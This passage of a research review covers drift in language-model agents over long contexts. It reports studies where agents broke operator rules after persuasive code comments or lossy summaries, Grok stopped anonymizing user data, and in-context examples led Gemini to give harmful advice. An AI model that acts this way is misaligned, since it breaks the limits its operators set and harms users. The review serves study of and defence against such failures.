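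When the researchers ran the tasks without the comments, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke the rule in the privacy tests, so a series of 12 tasks alone wasn't enough to cause drift. In a test about storing passwords in code, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule increasingly often even without the comments. A second check found no sign that they had planned to break it, so these may have been ordinary mistakes.

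The agents didn't always move in the safer direction. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymizing user data when comments argued that the full data was more useful. Not every violation was clearly a fault, either. Some comments contained new information, such as a notice that auditors had objected to the practice the rule required, and a careful programmer might well stop and ask before following the rule.

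### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

In 2025, Afonin and colleagues found that examples of bad behavior in one narrow area can make a model give bad answers on unrelated subjects. They explained this as a conflict between safety training and following the context, and telling the model to put the context first made the effect stronger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that the examples in such experiments both expose the model to harmful text and present that text as behavior to continue.

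Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice, either as worked examples of an assistant's replies or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it 64 questions, most of them about other things, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge the answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with the worked examples than with the documents, where it stayed below 1 percent. The gap was almost the same with reckless advice about extreme sports. After the worked examples, the model recommended that a person who felt isolated after moving abroad cut off their social support.

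A further test varied both whether the documents were harmful or safe and whether the prompt included a request to continue in the same style. The safe documents were about as long as the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the advice.

| Documents | Request to continue | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | no | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
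| Safe | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Neither length nor exposure to harmful text was enough by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also simply reflect instruction following, since a model that follows instructions will produce harmful answers if told to imitate harmful text.

Another of their tests was closer to an ordinary conversation, with the harmful replies in real assistant turns and no request for the model to continue them. Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 4.8 percent of the time in that test. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between worked examples and documents. Adding more examples also didn't steadily increase misalignment. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often.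 A formula in which each example adds evidence for the bad behavior would predict a stronger effect with more examples.

### Reminders and summaries

Restating the goal seems to help a little. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play a customer with a set goal and reminded them of it at turns 4 and 7. The reminders raised a model judge's ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The researchers also measured how far each model's token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. For Llama-3.1-8B, reminders lowered the estimated long-run level of this gap from 20.4 to 17.6.

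They argue that drift levels off because something pulls the model back whenever its gap from the other model gets large. Their evidence is that large gaps tended to shrink on the next turn. But this would also happen if the gap varied at random around a fixed average, since an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. Two different models will also disagree from the first turn, so a steady gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that either has drifted from the goal.

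A reminder's content matters more than its presence. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long series of records and number each one. Around step 100, he added ten to the number in one of the model's replies. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, it recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

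In another test, Serval put irrelevant text before every message. The model made counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when a reminder gave the correct count. Neutral text of the same length worked less well than the reminder, so the information itself made the difference. Repeating the task's rules before each record did not help. In all eight of those runs, the model made a mistake recognizing duplicate records within the first 25 steps.

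Many agents summarize older turns when the history gets too long. This can remove a bad pattern, but it can also remove the rules the agent is supposed to follow. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models with rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After a summary replaced the older turns, the models broke rules in 30 percent of trials. When the prompt contained no rule, they did what the rules would have forbidden in 47 percent.

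Omitting the rule from the summary caused the violations, at least in the one model tested for this. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rules with an unsummarized history of 5,900 tokens. When a summary left the rule out, the model broke it 60 percent of the time. When the rule was put back into the same summary, the model never broke it. That history is short by current standards, so length might still matter in much longer ones.

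Summarizing raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for safety norms, which models often follow without being told because of their training. Chen eliminated the violations in all seven models by leaving the rules out of the summarizing step and reinserting them afterward, which added about 47 tokens. In a smaller test, rules also survived when they were in a system message that the software preserved.

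Ordinary project decisions can disappear in the same way. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes an 88-turn conversation that mentioned 20 unusual requirements once each, such as using Python 3.11 because the client hadn't upgraded. The model followed all of them when it could see the full conversation, but after the conversation had been summarized repeatedly, it lost some and went back to the usual defaults.
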